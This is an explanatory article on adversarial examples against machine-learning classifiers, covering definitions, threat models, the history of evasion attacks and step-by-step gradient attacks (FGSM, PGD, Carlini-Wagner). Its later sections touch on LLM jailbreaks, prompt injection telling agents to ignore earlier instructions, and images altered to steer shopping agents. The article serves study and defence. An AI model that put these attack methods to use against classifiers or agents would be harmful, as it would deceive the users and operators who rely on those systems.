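# Adversarial examples as a security threat: constrained and unconstrained attacks on machine learning models

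## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a machine learning model to make a mistake. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the best-known one from a photograph of a panda. They raised or lowered each colour value in the photograph by the same tiny amount, choosing the directions from the internals of GoogLeNet, a neural network that names the main object in an image. The altered picture looks identical to the original to a person. GoogLeNet's answer changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019), an article on the data-science news site KDnuggets.

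The step measured .007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, roughly one unit in an ordinary image file, which records each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture that went into print. If so, an attacker who could only upload ordinary image files could not have used this panda image. The experiment revealed something about how the network computes, but it did not establish whether anyone could attack a deployed system that way.

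### A narrow definition and a broad one

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it is a slightly changed version of an input that the model had handled correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for images that they had altered imperceptibly until a network misclassified them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted perturbation to a real one. A perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the attacker's input and the original.

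OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) introduced the broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The attacker does not have to start from an existing input, and the example does not have to resemble anything.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term while helping to write the 2013 paper. He concedes that the field has no agreed definition, and he prefers the broad one. His example is an apple he photographed in a mesh bag after looking for a setting that would fool a model. A state-of-the-art vision model returned a single tag, "material". Goodfellow counts the photograph as an adversarial example even though nobody had perturbed an earlier image to make it. He measures the error against the correct answer rather than human perception, since people fall for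 illusions too. He also counts failed attempts, because otherwise every model would by definition have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples.

The choice of definition matters for security because defenders prepare for the inputs their definition covers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright detector. The pirate's viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen, so the pirate has no reason to keep the change small. A detector that withstood every invisible change could still miss the cropped stream.

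Reported attacks look more like the boxing match than the panda. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 100-2 E2025, describes several. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Because the researchers examined only uncertain samples, they would have missed any page that fooled the detector with full confidence. The NIST taxonomy describes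 adversarial examples as similar to the original sample, but it classifies masks and deepfakes as the same type of attack.

Researchers still use the narrow definition because it makes attack images easier to label. They need the right answer to mark a model's answer as wrong, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the perturbation is small enough, they can copy the label from the original picture. Goodfellow calls this a "toy game" that is useful for basic research but is not a model of real-world security. In the terms of the broad definition, the panda example is a constrained perturbation, a change to a given input that must stay within a stated limit. The other extreme is the unconstrained input, where the attacker may submit anything.

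### Classifiers and their attackers

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the list of colour values in an image, and returns one label from a fixed set. It computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. With two labels, a single score is enough. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked malicious-PDF detectors that computed a single score g(x) for each file and labelled the file legitimate if g(x) was below zero and malicious otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes, here g(x) = 0. An attacker could stop just past the boundary, but the defender could then undo the attack by shifting the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker who pushes the score as far below zero as the permitted changes allow.

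The loss is a number that measures how badly a model's scores fit a given label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the loss over many examples. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input, either to raise the loss on the correct label or to lower it on a wrong one. The gradient makes this practical because it lists, for each value in the input, how fast the loss or a score changes when that value changes a little. In an example from OpenAI, a model rates a picture 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. The gradient shows which tiny changes to the picture would raise the "cat" score, and the attacker makes those changes. If the model returned only the word "airplane", the attacker would not have this guidance, but the model would still make the same mistakes.

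An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder trying to get past face recognition at the door of a secure building has to be mistaken for someone with access, not just for anyone else. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, call untargeted attacks error-generic and targeted attacks error-specific, because older security research had already used "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or sample.

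Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, which for Vassilev and colleagues includes any defence around the model. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, usually by submitting inputs and reading the answers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of the system, such as the model but not the filter in front of it.

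A black-box attacker knows more than the name suggests. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training data were pictures of animals. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" for very different amounts of access. Readers therefore learn little from a report of black-box success unless they know what the attacker could submit to the model and what the model returned.

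### Attacks on the training data

Adversarial examples are used against models that have finished training. The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, which happens during training, the attacker changes what the model learns by tampering with the training data, their labels, the model's parameters or the training code. In an evasion attack, which happens during deployment, the attacker designs the input and leaves the model unchanged. Security researchers call attacks with adversarial examples evasion attacks. Other attacks on deployed models have different aims, such as recovering private training data or copying the model.

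Backdoor poisoning spans both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the trained model. Biggio and Roli reproduce a case in which a model classifies a stop sign carrying such a pattern as a speed-limit sign. A sticker designed against an untampered model could cause the same error, and the two would look alike from the roadside. However, cleaning the training data may remove a backdoor, but it does nothing about a sticker that exploits what the model learned from untampered data.

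### Measuring a perturbation

The narrow definition needs a measure of "small", and researchers take it from mathematical norms. Three are common:

- The L0 norm counts the values that changed.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

A norm budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that the rules allow, for example an L∞ norm of 8/255.

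A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, here scaled from 0 to 1. One attacker shifts every value by 8/255, while another turns a single black pixel white.

| Change to the image | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | about 0.031 | about 12.2 | 150,528 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | about 1.73 | 3 |

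The L2 size is 8/255 × √150,528 for the overall shift and √3 for the white pixel. The white pixel is therefore about seven times smaller than the overall shift by L2, but about 32 times larger by L∞. An attack within one norm's budget can far exceed another's, so a claim that a model withstands "small" changes is incomplete without the norm and the size limit.

The faint shift is also the more dangerous one, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explain why with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. Suppose the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score. Each move adds ε times the size of that value's weight. With n values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn, or about 4,722m for the image above. The white pixel adds at most about 3m if its weights are of average size. Adding pixels to the image would increase the shift's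 effect on the score but leave its L∞ norm at 8/255. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that these networks behave linearly enough for the same calculation to apply. As evidence, they offered the success of attacks that rely on this assumption and take little compute.

Random noise has no such effect, because its upward and downward effects on the model's output mostly cancel. In an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations about one-sixteenth as large, computed for a specific network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

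Norms are only a rough guide to meaning, even on simple images. Goodfellow compared distances between handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair of different digits in L2 distance, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel was 4.8 from its clean original but was still a 4. An L2 limit large enough to allow this noise would therefore also let an attacker turn one digit into another. L∞ did better here, with a distance of 0.3 for the noise and 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits. He considers such distances irrelevant for malware, where what matters is whether the altered code still works.

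### From spam filters to the panda

Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but its continuous history starts with spam filtering. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that data-mining methods assumed the data did not change in response to the classifier, while spammers were rewriting their messages to defeat it. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly and showed how to reverse-engineer a linear one. Such a filter gives each word a weight, and a spammer who learns the weights can change the words with the largest weights first and keep the message readable.

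Practitioners were trying similar things by hand. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words added. According to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he used the messages that got through to train an "evil" filter, which helped him choose better words. He presented two attacks at a conference at MIT in 2004, and wrote in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that one had failed and the other worked but was impractical.

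Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist such attacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDFs succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers and had not really tested the nonlinear one. Biggio and colleagues instead followed the gradient of the nonlinear classifier's score, and evaded both linear and nonlinear detectors. Their attack only added keywords to a file, since deleting parts of a PDF can break it. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who knew the type of classifier but not its parameters did only slightly worse by training a substitute on 100 files. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to break nonlinear PDF detectors.

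Szegedy and colleagues arrived at gradient-based attacks in the same year with no attacker in mind. They wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by L2, that would produce a label they chose. The changes they found were nearly invisible, although Biggio and Roli recount that the group had expected visible changes to the background or the object. In their published examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture "ostrich". Many of their altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different data. The panda example was published a year later.

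According to Biggio and Roli, this origin led to the main misconception about evasion, that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible. The smallest change that flips a label measures how sensitive a model is, but an attacker who can make a larger change will use it to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong label.

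## What the attacker is free to change

Every attack with an adversarial example can be written as one problem. The attacker looks for the input that makes the model's error as large as possible, and searches only among the inputs that they are able and willing to submit. That set is the attacker's action space, A. If f is the model, L is the loss and y(x′) is the correct label for an input x′, the attacker's problem is to

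maximise L(f(x′), y(x′)) over all x′ in A.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t instead minimises L(f(x′), t), over those inputs in A for which t is wrong.

In the panda attack, A contains every x + δ, where x is a fixed photograph and δ is within the norm budget ε. This set is a norm ball around x, and if the ball is small enough, every picture in it has the same correct label as x. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences and call them the standard rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives an x drawn at random from the data and may add any perturbation within the budget.

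In the formula, the defender moves first, because the attacker maximises over a model that is already fixed. If attackers had to commit to a method first, the defender could collect the resulting inputs and train on them. Goodfellow says the defender usually wins that version of the game.

A larger action space cannot hurt the attacker, who can ignore the extra options. The same is true of extra knowledge. Gilmer and colleagues use this principle to check published results. Some papers report that a model resists white-box attacks better than black-box ones, although a white-box attacker could copy anything a black-box attacker does. In those cases, the white-box search probably got stuck.

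A defender still has to assume some limits on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the stored network, or change a picture so much that it shows something else. They give two common ways to measure robustness against a limited attacker. One averages the largest loss that the attacker can cause within the budget. The other averages the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, but this makes sense only if there is an original input to measure from, which many attackers do not have.

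### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues divide action spaces into five classes, based on where the starting point comes from and what the final input must be like.

| Action space | Starting point | What the attacker must preserve | Who must not notice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | Everything a person can see or hear | Anyone who compares the input with the original | None found |
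| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | The particular content | Nobody | Pirated boxing stream |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The appearance of a real input | A person who sees only the result | Face-recognition watchlist |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice, or none | A type of content or a function | Nobody | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice, or none | Nothing | Nobody | Stolen phone |

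The pirate streaming the boxing match has to start from that match, because the customers, who are in effect accomplices, want to watch it. Someone who tries to get compromising pictures of a particular person past a social network's filter belongs to the same class. The people who see those pictures are neither accomplices nor opponents, but the attacker fails if they cannot recognise the victim.

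In the watchlist example, cameras compare every face in a restricted area with a database of banned people. The guards who patrol the area do not know the banned faces, but they make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for suspicious behaviour. A group of banned people wants to get any one of its members inside. The guards limit that member to disguises that look like a real, mostly uncovered face, and without the guards the attack would be unconstrained. Nobody compares the disguise with the face underneath, so it does not matter how different the two are.

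A voice assistant command hidden in a television advertisement belongs in the same category as the watchlist case only if someone in the room could become suspicious and the device does not confirm the command aloud. If the device announces the purchase, the attacker gains little by disguising the command.

Spammers write their own messages, so they have no original to stay close to. The advertisement only has to reach the reader and be legible, and some spammers draw whole images from scratch to get the text past a filter. Malware belongs to the same class because the program has to keep working, whether or not anyone looks at it. A spammer who has to deliver one particular message has less freedom and is closer to the pirate's position.

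A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera, because nobody is watching and the object does not have to resemble a face. However, the thief has to build the object, and a phone such as the iPhone X measures depth as well as brightness. Gilmer and colleagues treat physical feasibility separately because it can limit attackers in any of the five classes.

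The guards impose a stealth constraint, meaning that a person or monitoring system must not notice the attack. The spammer works under a payload constraint, meaning that the input must still serve its purpose. An attack can meet either constraint without meeting the other. A recording of a television screen still shows the boxing match but looks suspicious, while a good disguise looks ordinary but hides the original face.

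### Three meanings of "unconstrained"

Researchers use "unconstrained" to describe inputs, a kind of adversarial example and a method of calculation. The thief's object is an unconstrained input.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) also describes its attackers as "unconstrained", but they face a condition that the thief does not. In the proposed contest, defenders submit models that tell birds from bicycles. Attackers receive the complete model and its code and may submit any image, with no norm budget. An image counts only if every human judge agrees that it is unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle, and one confident mistake on such an image breaks the defence. The model may abstain, though it must reach 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images. A picture of random static that the model labelled "bicycle" would not count, because the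 judges would not see a bicycle in it. In the five-way scheme, the images that count are content-constrained inputs.

The term in that paper's title, "unrestricted adversarial example", fits this case better. It means an input that has no norm budget but must keep its meaning for a human. Researchers differ on how much else it must keep. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) requires the example to stay faithful to the meaning of the original, but widens the original from one image to a concept, such as a particular corgi or corgis in general. The attacker generates a new picture of the dog, in any pose or setting, and does not have to stay near any one photograph.

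*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) adds a stealth constraint. People must give the altered image the same label as the original and rate altered images about as real as unaltered ones, with average ratings differing by at most 0.2 on a five-point scale. The paper traces the idea that the image should look unmodified partly to the bird-or-bicycle contest. However, the contest judges decide only what the picture shows, so an obviously edited bird would be a valid entry.

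Fazlija and colleagues call their condition "imperceptibility", but it is weaker than indistinguishability. Their participants rated randomly assigned images one at a time and might never see the original of an altered image. This tests whether an image looks suspicious by itself, as the guards do with a face. None of the six attacks they tested on 346 participants met even this weaker condition. An attack without a norm budget may therefore fail a stealth constraint that its designers believed it met.

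"Unconstrained optimisation" describes how someone solves the attacker's problem, whatever the attacker is allowed to do. In Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest change that gives a photograph x the label t, the direct problem is to minimise the distance D(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = t. That is hard to solve, so they moved the condition on the label into the quantity to be minimised:

minimise D(x, x′) + c · L(f(x′), t).

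The constant c sets how heavily a poor fit to the label t counts relative to distance. The search can now pass through images that the network still labels correctly, which makes it easier to run. But moving away from x still adds to the total, so the method tends to produce a near copy of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues also keep one hard limit, which is that each colour value must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker can therefore use almost unconstrained optimisation to make a perturbation that nobody can see.

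### Whether any attacker needs an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation and found no convincing example. They accept that subtlety often helps, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. But attackers who cannot make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or choose a different starting point.

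Gilmer and colleagues base much of their argument on how much effort different attacks take. Papers on defences often describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs however good the classifier is. Carlini and colleagues add that real attackers may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars crash.

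This reply is strongest against an attacker who wants one crash. Someone who wanted the fault to last for months, or to affect only automated cars, would have a reason to leave the sign looking normal, because a road crew would soon put a fallen sign back up and human drivers would notice it too. But the sign would only have to look like an ordinary stop sign, perhaps a worn one. Passers-by do not compare it with its earlier appearance, so the attacker needs a non-suspicious input and can make changes well outside a small norm ball.

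The other examples that Gilmer and colleagues took from the literature fail for similar reasons:

- **Licence plates.** A driver might want a plate that traffic cameras misread but that looks normal to a police officer. However, people can review the photographs, and anyone wrongly fined can go to court. A spray that overexposes every photograph, or some fake mud, would defeat human reviewers as well.
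- **Cheques.** Someone could alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. The bank would keep an image that did not match the transaction, and a teller who examined it would reverse the payment. Ordinary forgery avoids this problem.
- **Door guards.** An intruder who has to pass for a particular employee could wear patterned glasses that fool the camera. A high-quality prosthetic disguise would fool the guard too.

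The licence plate comes closest to needing stealth, because the driver has something to lose if the officer notices the change, but the officer still only has to see a normal plate with the right characters. No observer in any of these cases has the original and looks for differences. The standard rules also measure stealth poorly, since some changes that people barely notice, such as shifting the whole picture by one pixel, have a large norm.

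### The test set attack

The standard rules allow an attack that changes nothing. In the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs, such as held-out test images, until the model gets one wrong. Against a model with a 5% error rate, this takes 20 attempts on average. The perturbation is zero, so the attack fits within any norm budget and there is no alteration to detect.

Gilmer and colleagues report that every defence they surveyed made some errors on clean test inputs, so an attacker could succeed by submitting unmodified inputs until the model misclassified one. Many defences also lower accuracy on clean inputs, which makes this attack easier. If a defence improved robustness within the norm ball but raised the error rate on clean inputs from 5% to 10%, the average number of attempts needed would fall from 20 to 10.

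People already carry out something like this attack for fun. "Not Hotdog" is a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues collected Twitter posts from users who had fooled it and reproduced similar pictures, including ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The users presumably had no special expertise, and they did not know how the model worked.

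The test set attack suits attackers who do not care which input succeeds and who can tolerate failed attempts. The group on the watchlist meets the first condition because any member will do, but the pirate does not, because there is only one match to stream. A social network might prevent an attacker from meeting the second by banning an account after its first prohibited upload, which would leave the attacker one query. In his lecture, Goodfellow uses "test set attack" for a slightly different attack, in which the attacker finds a single mistake and then sends the same input every time. This is worse for the defender because the attacker has to search only once.

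### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence which increases test error should be assumed to make a system less secure. They reason that a model with errors in a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a subsection under his own name. He argues that the volume of errors is not relevant in most cases, and that security depends more on whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

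His example is the method behind the panda picture. For a given model, original and step size, it computes exactly one altered image. The set of all such images has no volume in the input space, yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify them, and an attacker can compute them directly.

The paper cites, for a different purpose, a result that supports him. On one synthetic dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in models that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. The test set attack would need more than 100 million attempts on average against such a model. Counting errors on random inputs would wrongly suggest that the model is almost perfectly safe.

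Goodfellow recommends that defenders choose a model by estimating the conditions it will face, including how often attackers will be present. Suppose a defence loses c percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains g points on attacked ones. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, the defence raises overall accuracy when pg > (1 − p)c, which means p > c/(c + g). In his lecture, Goodfellow applies this comparison to adversarial logit pairing, a defence tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The defence beats an undefended model only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks. This threshold implies that the defence gains about 13 times as much accuracy on attacked inputs as it loses on clean ones.

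The 7.1% figure depends on Goodfellow's stated simplifying assumptions that all errors are equally harmful and that attackers are no more likely to appear when the model is weak. The gain, g, also comes from tests with only one attack algorithm. A better attack would reduce g, so the defence would need a higher share of attacks to be worthwhile. The calculation still shows why a rise in clean error isn't enough by itself to reject the defence. A system under constant attack may do better by giving up some clean accuracy, although one that is rarely attacked should not.

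### The norm ball as a research problem

Goodfellow calls the norm ball a toy game for basic research, and adds in a footnote to the same paper that such research may later matter for security. In his lecture, he says that researchers should make ε as large as they can without changing the correct label, to test a model on as many points as possible. On this view, it is a misconception that the perturbation has to be invisible.

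Carlini and colleagues defend the norm ball because it makes claims testable. If researchers claim that a model withstands every perturbation up to a stated size, one successful attack within that size disproves the claim. Without a stated limit, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. They accept that robustness inside the ball does not imply security against realistic attackers, but they think a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against those attackers too.

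That last step works when the attacker can realistically make every change in the ball. An attacker who uploads image files and controls every pixel can do this, apart from rounding. The step may fail for an attacker who can only paint a road sign or has to keep a program running, because many of the changes in the ball are then impossible. The attacker's knowledge also matters, since someone limited to ten queries may not find an error that takes white-box access to find.

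Progress on the norm ball has disappointed the people who proposed it. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method would solve this toy problem and also work on inputs that nobody could easily label. By 2018 the best defences were those trained directly on the norm-ball measure, and they did not generalise outside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this is a reason to find more realistic tests.

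Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks and defences are hard to compare for large language models because almost any text is a legitimate attack. With images, replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers required the altered picture to still show a cat. A jailbreak, an input that gets a language model past its safeguards, needs no such limit, because the model should never give out certain harmful instructions, whatever the prompt. It is also unclear which prompts count as valid attacks, since asking the model to repeat a harmful passage reveals no new weakness.

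Rando and colleagues want well-defined sub-problems for language models, like the one the norm ball provided for images. They argue that a field which cannot solve narrow, formal problems has little hope of solving broad, vague ones. They also present the opposing view, that researchers have dropped artificial limits because they are finally working on real security. They answer that both kinds of work are valid if researchers state which kind they are doing. This division is reasonable, but it does not justify the work that Gilmer and colleagues criticised, in which researchers studied the formal problem and claimed a benefit for security.

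### Images shown to software agents

Gilmer and colleagues allowed that a case requiring indistinguishability might appear later. Software agents are an obvious place to look for one. These programs, built on language models, read outside material such as web pages and then act on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that material. Rando and colleagues describe attackers who hide instructions in harmless-looking text, but they treat the attacker's input as unbounded. Most of the current attacks they discuss are handwritten commands, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. In discussing agents, they cover planted instructions but not altered images, so they do not provide a case that requires indistinguishability.

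Altered images are a more promising candidate because people may look at the same page as the agent. Suppose a seller alters a product photograph so that shopping agents choose the product. The seller has a reason to hide the change, since customers who notice something odd may complain or go elsewhere. But the seller chose the photograph and never has to show anyone the original, so the altered picture only has to look like a normal product photograph. This makes it a non-suspicious input.

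In a stricter case, the attacker would have to alter a particular picture that somebody else already knows well, and would have no easier way to influence the agent. The observer would also have to compare the two versions by eye, because if the shop kept the original file, a computer could compare them exactly and detect an invisible change as easily as a visible one. The example of the hypothetical seller does not rule out such a case, and a documented attack on an agent could still provide one.

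## Finding a perturbation by following the model's gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda image with the simplest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and takes a single step.

### One step

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original image x, with one entry for each of the image's n values. For a small enough perturbation δ, the loss changes almost like a linear function:

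L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

An L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever happens to the other values. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. Making that choice for every value gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t computes the gradient of the loss on t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

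FGSM ignores the size of each gᵢ because changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change. An L2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes, so the best step is proportional to g and changes the values with the largest gradients most.

The attack needs only one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one step of training on that image. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. A deep network then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

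### A worked example

For a linear score, the approximation is exact and the gradient is the list of weights. Suppose the 224 × 224 colour image from earlier, with 150,528 values, is scored using weights that are each either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.01/255, or about 0.000039, to the score, and all 150,528 changes together add about 5.9.

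If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation, which grows only with the square root of the number of values, is √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015.

Suppose the score is converted to a probability in the usual way for two labels, and the image starts at a score of −2, a 12% probability of "cat". The aligned change raises the score to about 3.9 and the probability to 98%. The random change typically leaves the probability at 12%. Random noise would have to be 388 times larger to typically change the score by 5.9. It would then move every value in the image by about 1.5, when the values only run from 0 to 1.

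Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25.

### Many steps

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that was best at x may be poor a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For a photograph x with correct label y, a budget ε and a step size α, the attacker proceeds as follows:

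1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each value of x, and keep the result within the valid range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on y at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project the result into the ε-ball by moving any value that is more than ε from its original back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Clip any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
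6. Run the model on the result. Stop if the label is wrong, and otherwise return to step 2. If the steps run out, start again from a new random point.

An attack that stops at the first wrong label is enough to measure robust accuracy. An attacker who wants the model to assign high confidence to a wrong label would keep following the gradient until the loss stopped rising.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much PGD's extra steps strengthen an attack. With a budget of 8/255, they attacked a network they had trained on attacked inputs to make it more robust, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing it only with FGSM would have overstated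 its robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

The projection in step 4 has to happen during the search. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) studied attacks with a budget on the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and added a cap on the change to any single value. Attacks that enforced the cap at every step succeeded up to 88 percentage points more often than attacks that ignored it and clipped the finished perturbation. Clipping at the end removes part of the perturbation, while a search that enforces the cap throughout can compensate by changing other values.

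Random starts matter because gradient steps lead only to a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but may be lower than elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images. The searches ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying only on the gradient would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that such searches rarely reach.

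### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and maximises the loss. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced instead fixes the wrong label t and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. Carlini and Wagner kept Szegedy and colleagues' sum of a distance and a weighted loss, but replaced the loss. For the L2 norm, they

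minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, −κ).

With κ = 0, f is positive while another label has a higher score than t, and zero once t has the highest score. From then on, raising the score of t further does not lower f, so the search only shrinks the perturbation. With a larger κ, the search continues until the score of t exceeds the next highest by κ, which makes the model more confident in its mistake.

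They compared seven choices of f, and the best found perturbations about a third the size of those found by the worst. The worst was based on cross-entropy, the most common training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label. Its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image but about 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to change the image at the start of the search was therefore far too large later, when the search should have been keeping the distance small.

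Their attack also avoids clipping by writing each colour value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number w, and searching over w. To choose c, it repeats the search for 20 values, narrowing in on the smallest that still produces the label t. Each search takes up to 10,000 gradient steps, so the attack is much slower than FGSM, but none of the attacks took longer than a few minutes per image.

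The L∞ norm needed a different method because it depends only on the largest change. A gradient step that shrinks that change may let another grow past it, and the search can alternate between the two. Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time the search succeeded.

The attacks found a perturbation for every image and target label tested. Carlini and Wagner also rounded the results to the whole numbers that image files store, and counted only attacks that still worked after rounding. In one case, they changed the model's label for an ImageNet photograph by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel. Unlike the panda image, such a picture could be saved as an ordinary file and uploaded.

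### When the search fails

A successful attack proves that the model has an error within the budget, because anyone can check the input. If the attack fails, an error may still exist at an input the attack did not try. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Defensive distillation shows how large the difference can be. This defence trains one network, then trains a second of the same design on the probabilities the first assigns to each label. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against FGSM. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it every time.

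Carlini and Wagner traced much of the defence's earlier success to rounding. During training, the defence divides the network's scores by a constant, such as 100, before converting them to probabilities. The network learns to compensate by producing scores about 100 times larger, and the defence then drops the division when the network is in use. The probability of the chosen label becomes so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, so an attacker following that gradient makes no change to the input. Carlini and Wagner's f compares the scores directly, so its gradient does not round to zero.

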